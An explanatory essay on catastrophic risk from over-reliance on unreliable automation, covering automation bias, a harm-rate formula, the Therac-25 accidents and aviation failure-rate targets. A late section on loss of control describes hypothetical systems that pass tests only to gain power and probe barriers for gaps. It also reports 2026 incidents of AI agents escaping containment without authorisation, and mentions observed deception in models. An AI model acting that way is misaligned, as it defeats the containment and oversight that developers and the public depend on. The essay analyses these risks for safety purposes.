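# Human reliance on unreliable automated systems as a source of catastrophic risk

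## What it means to rely on an unreliable system

Automation means that a machine independently does a job that a person used to do. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines the word in nearly those terms. The job can be physical, like holding an aircraft at a set height. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See also count selecting data or making a decision.

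All automated systems sometimes fail, but most failures do little harm because somebody notices or the wrong result doesn't matter much. Serious harm requires that people act on the wrong output or have given the machine control, and that nothing else stops the mistake. Lee and See describe the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. People can also rely on automation too little. Lee and See describe operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

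### Faults, failures and safety

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses interchangeably. A fault is a cause, such as a bug or a broken wire. An error is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong as a result. A failure happens when the error reaches the user and the system no longer delivers what it should.

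A hypothetical pressure gauge has software that mishandles temperatures below freezing. This fault lies dormant all summer. On the first cold night, it puts a wrong number into the gauge's memory, which is an error. Many errors have no further effect, as when the next reading overwrites the wrong number before it reaches the display. The gauge fails if it shows the operator a safe pressure while the tank is over its limit.

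Avizienis and colleagues describe a chain that repeats at each level, so the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it, such as a plant. If the system under study includes the people around a machine, a wrong answer from the machine therefore counts as a fault in that system, which may or may not cause damage.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require of it, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. The probability means very little without the conditions, since a landing system that works 9,999 times in 10,000 in clear weather may be useless in fog. Safety concerns whether the system causes harm. A lift that stops at the nearest floor whenever a sensor malfunctions may be unreliable and still quite safe. Being stopped at a floor is its fail-safe state, a condition it can enter when something goes wrong and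 in which it does no harm, but an aircraft at cruising height has no such state.

The engineer Nancy Leveson puts the point more strongly in *Engineering a Safer World*: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." One of her cases is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have shut them was asleep in his cabin. The first officer should have stayed to see them shut, but he had gone back to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light, so he assumed that someone had closed them. Water flooded the undivided car deck, the ferry capsized, and 193 people died.

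In Leveson's reading, the people responsible for the ship, the harbour, the timetable and the voyage each decided "reliably" on the information they had, but none of them saw how their decisions would combine. That seems right about the designers and schedulers, but it is a stretch for the crew, since a man who was asleep when the ship departed was not reliable in any ordinary sense. The voyage of one of the *Herald*'s sister ships better supports the other half of her claim. A few years earlier, that ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident.

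### Trust, reliance and misuse

Reliance means acting on a system's output, or leaving a task to it, without an independent check. This behaviour differs from trust, an attitude that Lee and See define as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but use it because the alternative is too much work.

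Engineers sometimes use these terms differently. Avizienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and allow that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling, which is close to what Lee and See mean by reliance. Avizienis and colleagues gauge it by how much provision an organisation has made for the machine's failures, a measure that is useful under either name. The less provision the organisation has made, the more it is relying on the machine, regardless of how much its staff say they trust it.

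Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), gave the field its standard vocabulary for how people and automation go wrong together. It has four words:

- **Use** is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off.
- **Misuse** is over-reliance, that is, relying on a system more than its reliability in that task warrants.
- **Disuse** is under-reliance, where people ignore or switch off a system that would have done better than they do.
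- **Abuse** is what designers and managers do when they automate a function without regard for its effect on the people who must work with it.

Abuse is a different kind of problem from misuse and disuse. It happens earlier, when a system is being designed or budgeted, and Parasuraman and Riley argue that it can lead operators into both. If a company automates whatever it can and leaves the rest to its staff, the operator's job is determined by what the machine can't do. "Over-reliance" is a better term than "misuse" for most purposes, because "misuse" sounds like an accusation and the operator may have had little choice.

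They write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that these alarms often occur because whoever set the threshold did not consider how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a condition is present in one check out of 10,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of real cases but also goes off in 1 per cent of normal ones. In a million checks, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 real cases and goes off falsely about 10,000 times. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, so an operator who stops running to look is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore a real alarm. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) notes that research has often found over-reliance among operators as well as under-use.

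Automation bias, which is narrower than over-reliance, is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what the aid fails to flag. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who studied it for NASA, names the two resulting mistakes in *Automation*. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not detect it. In her laboratory task, a simplified flight simulation, participants had accurate gauges and an imperfect aid that announced trouble. They made a commission error if they pressed a button because the aid prompted them to while the gauge read normal, and an omission error if they missed a gauge in the red because the aid gave no alert.

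Wrong instructions and silent failures call for different defences. Somebody can question a wrong instruction before obeying it, and an organisation can require that check. With a silent failure, nothing prompts a check, so somebody has to be watching already. The tendency to stop watching is called complacency, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, links it to having several tasks competing for the operator's attention.

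*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the same terms to large language models, the software behind chatbots. It likewise treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. Its example is a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole.

### Counting harmful events

Four quantities give an estimate of how often an unreliable system will do harm:

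**harmful events per year = exposure × fault rate × miss probability × probability that the remaining barriers fail**

Exposure is how often people use the system where its failure could cause the harm in question. A ship's navigation system may run all day, but only the hours near shallow water count as exposure to grounding. The fault rate is the share of those uses in which the system gives a wrong output, which includes failing to warn when it should. Miss probability is the chance that the people supervising the system fail to catch an error it has made. A barrier is anything that can stop a fault from causing harm, such as a second system, another human check or an interlock (a device that physically blocks a dangerous action). The last term covers the barriers that remain after the supervisors have missed an error.

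In an invented example, people use a system a million times a year, and it produces one fault in every 10,000 uses, or 100 faults a year. Supervisors miss half of these, or 50, and one in 100 of the missed faults gets past the last barrier. That makes 0.5 harmful events a year, or one every two years on average.

Because the formula is a product, halving any one term halves the answer, to 0.25. The operator could use the system half a million times instead of a million. The manufacturer could reduce the fault rate to one in 20,000. The supervisors could catch three-quarters of faults instead of half, or the last barrier could let through one in 200. These changes differ enormously in cost, and each halves the answer only if the other terms stay the same. If people respond to the lower fault rate by using the system twice as often, the answer returns to 0.5.

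Halving the rate of harmful events also helps less than it seems to when the harm is grave. If the events occur at random, a rate of 0.5 a year gives a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one in ten years, and a rate of 0.25 still gives about 92 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires cutting the rate five-hundredfold, to about 0.001 a year.

The last two terms of this formula are conditional. The miss probability applies to faults that have occurred, and the barrier term applies only to faults that people have missed. Multiplying the terms is correct when the numbers have that meaning. The most tempting mistake is to measure the supervisors and the barrier separately and multiply the results as if they were independent.

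Suppose 50 of the 100 faults are obvious and 50 are subtle. The supervisors catch every obvious fault and miss every subtle one, so they still miss half. When engineers test the last barrier against all 100 faults, it lets one through, the same rate as before, but that fault is a subtle one. In practice, only the 50 subtle faults reach the barrier, so it lets through one in 50 of the faults that reach it. This results in one harmful event a year, double the first estimate.

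The gap can widen as the supervisors improve. Suppose they catch 99 faults out of 100, and the one they miss is the same one the barrier lets through. There is still one harmful event a year, whereas multiplying one in 100 by one in 100 would have predicted one a century. Avizienis and colleagues give a reason to expect this: faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, which the available means of detection cannot tell apart. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts or barriers fail together for one reason.

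Leveson has a more basic objection to any model that treats an accident as a chain of events with barriers along it. The analyst partly chooses what goes into the chain. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot who meant to steer for a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer. In the computer, "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for how the pilot's intention led to the wrong turn, including pilot error, a chart that did not match the computer's database, the computer's poor feedback, and the lack of an international standard. An analyst would assign each to a different term of the formula. On a strict reading, the computer had no fault at all, since it steered towards the beacon the pilot had entered.

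Part of this objection can be met by including in the fault rate every output that is wrong for the situation, even if the machine met its specification. This follows Avizienis and colleagues, who count a service as failed when the specification itself was inadequate. The rest of the objection stands. The formula helps show which term an estimate depends on and catch claims that cannot be right, but it will not find a hazard that nobody has thought of. It also covers only the harm done through the machine, so anyone deciding whether to switch the machine off needs to do the same calculation for people working without it.

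### What makes an error catastrophic

The formula counts events but does not measure their severity. A catastrophe, meaning mass loss of life or worse, usually starts from an error that would be trivial in another setting. The harm an error does depends largely on whether the system controls something dangerous, whether there is time to correct the error, and whether the same error happens in many places at once.

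Authority is the simplest of these. A wrong number that would only be embarrassing in a draft report may kill people if it is sent straight to a valve on a chemical tank. Authority need not be formal. If staff carry out every recommendation an advisory program makes, the program controls the valve as much as if it were connected directly. Designers can limit authority with interlocks, such as one that keeps train doors shut unless the train has stopped at a platform. Leveson points out that even this simple rule conflicts with another, that the doors must open anywhere in an emergency.

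Supervisors and barriers can help only if they have time to act. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) discusses what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tight coupling, where a change in one part of a system quickly affects many others and events can escalate before operators understand them. The paper credits much of the safety of air traffic control to the opposite arrangement, in which controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. The *Herald* had no such margin. Its accident report speculated that at under 18 knots, and in deeper water, people on the car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them. More time doesn't help if nobody is checking, as on the *Royal Majesty*, where the crew had at least a day.

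Software makes failures easy to repeat, because every copy has the same flaw. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that several organisations in infrastructure, healthcare or public safety may buy the same AI system, and a weakness in it can then disrupt all of them. They add that many systems misreading the same input could set off a sudden crash in financial markets.

A yearly average does not show whether failures happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has, on average, one software error every thousand years that kills a patient. If the errors are unrelated, about one patient dies each year across all the hospitals, and neighbouring hospitals can take in patients while the affected one fixes the problem. If all 1,000 run the same program and fail together once in a thousand years, the average is still one death a year, but all the deaths come on one day and no working hospital is left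 to take patients. The estimate for a widely copied system therefore needs to include both the yearly rate and the number of sites a single fault can affect at once.

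## Does the danger lie in the fault or in the reliance?

Harm through a machine requires both a wrong output and people who rely on it. Which of the two is seen as the real danger matters because it determines where the money goes. Someone who blames the fault will pay for testing and repair, while someone who blames the reliance will restrict what the machine may do. Some safety engineers instead blame the design of the whole system. Others worry about AI that is too capable, rather than too unreliable.

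### Four answers

The scientist and writer Gary Marcus made the case for blaming reliance in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. In 2023 he warned about what he called mediocre AI, meaning software that is unreliable but widely deployed. His examples were that year's chatbots, which often made things up, and a company called Adept, which had just raised $350 million to connect such models to practically any program. He worried about how many people used the software and how much of the world it could reach. "The critical variable is not intelligence but power", he wrote, and power often comes down to access, since an idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

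Much of Marcus's essay, though, is about deliberate misuse. His examples of how a great many people might die involve criminals and terrorists who use language models for fraud and propaganda. A more reliable model would not stop these people and might help them. Only his narrower point about access supports the reliance view, and it applies whether the system is stupid or clever.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They say people fear that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that this will end in a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep growing, so they want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They put much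 less faith in training a system to behave well once it is powerful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that organisations are slow to hand dangerous work to AI, mostly for good reasons. They cite a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions were partly based on the doctor's own decision. The example fits poorly with their optimism, since hospitals were already using the tool when it failed. They also leave out military AI, where some of the worst errors could occur.

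On the opposite view, the danger lies in the fault, because a machine that never erred would harm no one who trusted it. People buy machines so that they can rely on them without checking, and lift passengers don't inspect the cable before stepping in. If people rely on a machine less, they lose some of its benefit every time they use it, whereas a repair costs money once and leaves the benefit intact. It is also unreasonable to expect people to stay suspicious of something that nearly always works. This view assumes that accidents will not occur if nothing fails, which *Engineering a Safer World* lists among the most pervasive assumptions in engineering.

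Leveson rejects that assumption, and her main counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so their software shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

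A defender of the fault view can reply that the requirement was wrong and count that as a fault, as Avizienis and colleagues would. But every accident of this kind then involves a fault by definition, so "remove the faults" amounts to "prevent the accidents". Engineers also cannot test software against a requirement that nobody has thought of.

*System safety* (2018) quotes Leveson's alternative, which is to treat safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". Designers work out what the system must never do, then build in a way to enforce each limit. On a lander, for example, they might require the engines to keep running until a separate instrument shows that the ground is close. Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow, who concluded that accidents in some complex systems are inevitable.

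People who fear a loss of control think the gravest danger is a highly capable system that pursues the wrong aim, and that wrong answers and misplaced trust are secondary. Such a system might make very few mistakes. It could do well on every test to gain more power, and act against people only when they can no longer stop it. On this view, reliability can even increase the danger, because a system that carries out plans well will also do so when the plan is bad. Marcus reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has begun to worry about losing control of machines that improve themselves.

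### Changing one thing at a time

We can test whether any accident depended on the fault, the reliance or both by imagining a change to one while the other stays the same. With the same fault, would the harm still have happened if people had checked the output, added a barrier or kept the machine away from that job? And would it still have happened if people had relied on the machine in the same way but the fault had been absent?

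If repairing the fault or reducing the reliance would each have prevented the harm, the accident depended on both. If only the repair would have prevented it, reliance was irrelevant, as when a faulty battery catches fire in a drawer. If only reducing the reliance would have prevented it, the machine was working properly and people relied on it for more than it could do. Leveson's example is a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes work as designed, so no repair would have prevented the collision.

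The change in reliance has to be specific, because "relying less" could mean that an operator reads the screen more carefully or that the manufacturer fits an interlock, and these may have quite different results. A real case where someone made the change also helps, since people tend to imagine the outcome they want. The Therac-25 is an unusually good example because an earlier machine had the same fault.

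### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Eleven hospitals and clinics installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses to six people. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

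The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. Producing X-rays required a beam current about 100 times greater and a metal filter to spread and weaken them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The basic hazard was that the strong beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position. Machines of this type traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to prevent this, but Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

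On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and quickly corrected the entry. One part of the program set up the beam and another moved the turntable. If the correction came at the wrong moment, the turntable moved to match it but the beam settings did not change, and the software had no check for the mismatch. The screen showed that the beam was ready. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. On 11 April the same thing happened to another man, who died within three weeks.

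The Therac-20 had the same software bug that caused the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, but it did not rely on software alone to prevent an overdose. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had a Therac-20 that blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. This might happen three times a week and then not again for months. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways. The bug had hurt nobody because independent circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on.

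Accidents rarely provide a comparison this close to a controlled experiment. The Therac-20 differed from the Therac-25 in other ways, including being an older design that could run without a computer. But Borger reproduced the bug on the Therac-20 and saw the protective hardware shut the machine down, so there is little doubt that this hardware made the difference.

The important change was in how much the designers relied on the software. Reducing that reliance would have done much more for safety than a warier operator could. After the first burst at Tyler, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose of only 6 of the 202 units requested. The reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. She had learned in training that an overdose was virtually impossible, and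 she was used to error messages because they appeared all the time. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator also could not see or hear the patient, because neither the video nor the audio link to the treatment room was working.

The April accident suggests that the earlier patient would have died even if the operator had not pressed that key. In April, the operator turned the beam on only once before she heard a loud noise over the repaired intercom and ran into the room, and that single burst was fatal.

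The hospital could have prevented the April death by keeping the machine out of use. It had shut the machine down for testing, but AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one of them reportedly said an overdose was impossible. The hospital's physicist says AECL also told him it knew of no other overexposures. Leveson and Turner find this odd, since the company must have known of an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the year before. The hospital began treating patients with the machine again on 7 April, four days before the next overdose.

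Removing the fault would also have saved both men, since the beam would have matched the turntable. But AECL had already tried repair, with poor results. After the Hamilton accident it blamed a switch, modified the machines and told customers that its analysis showed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a hundred-thousandfold. Three months later a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. The staff looked for causes other than the machine and even x-rayed her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, they had not believed the machine could be responsible. AECL's work on the faults had also increased the hospital's reliance on the machine.

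In January 1987 another Yakima patient received an overdose, from a different software defect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been considering AECL's plan to fix the Tyler problem. As Leveson and Turner recount, an FDA official wrote that the plan would probably cure the faults it addressed, but that the agency could not be confident about the rest of the system. The machines had run for thousands of hours without accident because the overdoses depended on an operator acting within a very narrow window of time, and testing was unlikely to find every such case. The FDA demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, inspectors in AECL's own safety review could not be highly confident in two of the software's functions, and the company fitted interlocks there that did not depend on the computer.

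So the fault and the reliance were both necessary by this test, but their remedies differ in how much they prevent. Repairing a bug prevents the accidents that this bug would have caused, while an interlock also stops accidents from undiscovered bugs that lead to the same dangerous state. "There is always another software bug", Leveson and Turner write. They point out that anyone who blames the accidents on software error must conclude that either software has to be perfect or machines like this should not use it, and they consider both conclusions too pessimistic.

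The interlock worked well partly because instruments could detect the dangerous combination of beam and turntable, and turning the beam off left the machine in a safe state. But because the Therac-20's circuits reduced a lethal bug to a nuisance, nobody looked for the bug until people had died on the Therac-25, in which AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software without all of the hardware that had made it harmless. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, so a good record in one machine does not show that the software will be safe in another.

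Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, says that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She bases this on 30 years of investigating accidents and reading reports, but gives no count. If she is right, the Therac-25 case is unusual because it involved bugs that could be removed, and it makes the view that the danger lies in the fault look stronger than it should.

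### Why "mainly" has no answer

There is no unique answer to whether the Tyler deaths were due mainly to the bug or mainly to the missing interlock, because the effects of the two causes multiply. Consider two hypothetical machines that people use equally often. The old one produces 100 faults a year, and its barrier lets one in 1,000 through, which makes 0.1 harmful events a year. The new one produces 200 faults a year, and its barrier lets one in 100 through, which makes 2. The new machine causes 1.9 more harmful events a year.

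Suppose an investigator starts from the old machine and adds the extra faults first, which raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.2. Weakening the barrier then raises it to 2, so the faults account for about 5 per cent of the total increase. If the investigator weakens the barrier first, the rate rises from 0.1 to 1. Adding the faults then raises it to 2, so they account for about 53 per cent. The order of the changes therefore determines which one appears to be the main cause, even though the machines are the same in both cases.

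Comparing proportional changes avoids the problem of order, since the faults doubled while the barrier became ten times as likely to let a fault through. But that only describes the difference between two machines. In an accident on one machine, removing either cause would have prevented all of the harm, so 100 per cent of it could be attributed to each.

Investigators often name whichever cause they have reached when they stop looking further back. Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that they may stop at a cause that is familiar, correctable or politically acceptable. Her example is a friendly-fire shootdown over Iraq in 1994. The official chain of events went back only as far as the helicopter pilots' failure to change radio frequency, which made them look partly to blame. An independent account went further back, to the US commander of the operation.

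For someone deciding what to do, it is more useful to ask which term of the formula is cheapest to reduce, and which can be reduced far enough. The answers are often different. Take the invented system from earlier, which causes 0.5 harmful events a year and needs to get down to 0.001. Suppose the owners have these options:

| Measure | Cost | Effect on the rate |
|---|---:|---|
| Train the supervisors | £100,000 | Halves it once; more training adds nothing |
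| Repair the software | £1 million each time | Halves it each time |
| Add an interlock | £2 million | Divides it by 100 |
| Use the system for a fifth of the work | Four-fifths of the benefit | Divides it by 5 |

Training is the cheapest way to halve the rate, but it leaves 0.25 harmful events a year. Repair would have to halve the rate nine times, which would cost £9 million, if the engineers could find that many faults. The interlock brings the rate down to 0.005, and limiting the system to a fifth of the work then brings it to 0.001. If the owners can't accept losing so much of the benefit, they can combine the interlock with training and two rounds of repair, which leaves 0.000625 and costs £4.1 million. These figures assume that each measure works as well with the others in place as it does alone, but real measures often don't.

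Real costs and effects are much harder to establish, especially for the fault rate. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. Leveson notes that the report did not justify this number and that it excluded remaining software errors. If this was the chance per treatment, the error would occur about once in 250 million treatments. The machine at Tyler had treated just over 500 patients before the first of its two fatal overdoses.

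Reducing one term can also make something else worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but does more damage when it does. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Cutting exposure has drawbacks too. In February 1987, on regulators' instructions, AECL recommended that hospitals stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, and the halt lasted until August. The machine had also been treating people successfully, and Leveson and Turner say that science alone cannot settle when to forbid a device that saves lives.

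Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that requiring a person to approve every action of an AI system removes most of the benefit of automation. They expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful competitor. They would rather give a system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible where possible, and use monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong. That seems better than requiring approval for every action, though some harms, such as a radiation overdose, can't be reversed.

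### When the system has the wrong aim

The loss-of-control view poses a harder problem for these calculations because they treat faults as accidents, whereas a system might search for a way past the barrier. Suppose a barrier blocks all but one of 1,000 routes. A fault that takes a route at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. A system that tries a different route each time will get through within 1,000 attempts. Engineers who tested the barrier only against random faults would overestimate its strength against such a system. The measured fault rate could be just as misleading if the system behaved well only during tests.

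In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (systems that take actions on a computer rather than only answering questions) reached outside computer systems without authorisation while developers were testing them. The developers had relied on containment that failed, which differs from the usual picture of over-reliance, where users trust wrong advice. The outside systems would have been safe if either the containment had worked or the agents had kept to what they were allowed to do.

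These incidents are consistent with the reliance view as a claim about access, which is how Marcus puts it, but not as a claim that users are too trusting. If trusting a barrier is enough to count as reliance, almost any accident will fit the view, so anyone defending it fairly has to specify beforehand what check would have been sufficient. Suppose developers test their containment against agents that are trying to get out and remove every connection the work does not need, but an agent gets out anyway. The only advice that would then follow from the reliance view is not to run the system.

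In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced system does enormous harm by acting against the intent of its developers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further observation or research might settle the question. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

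They also argue that an AI system has to be shown to work reliably on less critical tasks before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and people would shut it down and redesign it. This is a good reply to the fear that a machine will misunderstand its orders, but a much weaker one to the fear that it will understand them and behave well only until it has power.

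The essay acknowledges that leading models have already shown some deception. It treats this as an engineering problem in which defenders have some advantages, because they can examine the system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and add more barriers outside the system. People who fear a loss of control expect a superintelligent system to defeat all of these measures. That disagreement is about systems far more capable than any that developers have tested, so evidence from present models can only partly resolve it.

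The 2026 incidents weaken one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Their argument that systems must earn access assumes that people grant it, but in these incidents agents reached outside systems without authorisation. The incidents were far from catastrophic, and stronger security on the outside systems, which the essay recommends against both misuse and misalignment, might have stopped them.

Even if the danger starts with a system that has the wrong aim, errors and misplaced trust are not necessarily secondary. Such a system still needs some way to affect the world, and the easiest way to get it may be for people to grant it access because it has seemed reliable. Limiting access therefore makes sense whether the danger lies in the fault or in the reliance, but the two views differ on how long the limits will last. If more capable systems are better at finding gaps, a barrier's good record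 against older models doesn't show that it will stop a new one, and developers need to test it again before they rely on it.

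## Setting a tolerable failure rate and testing whether it is met

Someone has to decide whether the hypothetical system's target of 0.001 harmful events a year is low enough, and that depends on how bad the harm would be. Engineers in several industries sort failures by severity and permit lower rates for more severe failures. They then have to show that a system meets its permitted rate, but for the strictest rates nobody has found a practical way to do this by testing.

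### Rates for each class of severity

Civil aviation has an unusually explicit scale. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft manufacturers, classifies "failure conditions", meaning the effects that one or more failures have on an aircraft and the people in it. Each class has a ceiling on its average probability per flight hour:

| Class | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour |
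|---|---|---:|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple", so its "catastrophic" class includes accidents far smaller than mass loss of life. Its severity scale goes no higher than the loss of an aircraft. By the scale's logic, a system that could kill 100,000 people should have a lower maximum failure rate, so "one in a billion" is a lenient standard for it.

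The FAA requires a system to meet the numerical limit and, with narrow exceptions, to have no single failure that can cause a catastrophe. If a supposedly one-in-a-billion failure happens in practice, a calculation showing it to be that rare won't satisfy the rule.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA recounts, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so they wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

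**1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour**

The first number was an order-of-magnitude estimate, the second a rough estimate and the third an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each occurring at the maximum allowed rate, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, the same rate the regulators had attributed to all causes combined.

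A failure rate of one in a billion can still lead to accidents because fleets fly a great deal. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a single failure condition at this rate has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. With 100 such conditions, each at the maximum permitted rate, the fleet would suffer about ten accidents over the same period.

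The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because aircraft built using them, along with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have had an acceptable safety record. That record is a better justification than the original derivation, but it reflects all three practices together, so an industry that lacks the other two can't simply adopt the figures.

### Per hour, per demand and per year

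Other industries use different units. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. It rates a system that works continuously by its dangerous failures per hour. An emergency shutdown system may sit idle for years, so the standard rates it by how often it fails when needed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail, is a frequency per year of reactor operation.

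| Target | Unit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---:|
| FAA, one catastrophic failure condition | Flight hour | 1 in a billion |
| SIL 4, continuous use | Hour | 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4, occasional use | Demand | 1 in 10,000 |
| US core-damage goal | Reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |

The last two limits are the same number but mean different things. If a plant needs its shutdown system once a year, a system that fails once in 10,000 demands will fail about once in 10,000 years. If the plant needs it every day, the system will fail about once in 27 years.

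The core-damage goal works out at about one in 100 million per hour. This is ten times aviation's ceiling, but it covers every way a core can be damaged, whereas the aviation ceiling applies separately to each of an assumed 100 failure conditions. A hundred reactors that only just met the goal would have one core-damage accident a century on average.

The unit for a failure rate is a matter of judgement, even within one industry. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a failure of flight-control electronics is most likely to endanger an aircraft at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour.

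### Working a budget backwards

Once someone has set a tolerable rate of harm, the formula for harmful events can be used in reverse to find the permitted fault rate. Suppose the owners of another invented system will accept at most one catastrophe in 1,000 years. People use the system a million times a year, supervisors miss half of its errors, and one missed error in 100 gets past the last barrier. Then:

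**1,000,000 × fault rate × 0.5 × 0.01 ≤ 0.001 a year**

**fault rate ≤ 0.001 ÷ 5,000 = 2 in 10 million uses**

The system can therefore be allowed one fault every five years. If the supervisors miss everything, the permitted rate halves. If the barrier lets through one error in 10 rather than one in 100, the permitted rate falls to 2 in 100 million. The owners should do this calculation with the worst values they find believable, because an optimistic guess about the supervisors or the barrier will make the system look good enough when it isn't.

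### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run the system n times and see no faults. If its true fault rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p times n is about 3. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of showing no faults.

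Testing whether the budget's limit of 2 in 10 million is met requires 3 ÷ 0.0000002, or 15 million, trials without a failure. Testing for a rate of one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Whether 15 million trials are practical depends on what a trial involves. At one a second, with a computer checking the results, they take less than six months. If each takes an hour, they need about 1,700 years of machine time, though 1,000 copies running in parallel would finish in under two years. If the owners instead put the system into service and count failures, they will have their answer after relying on it for 15 years.

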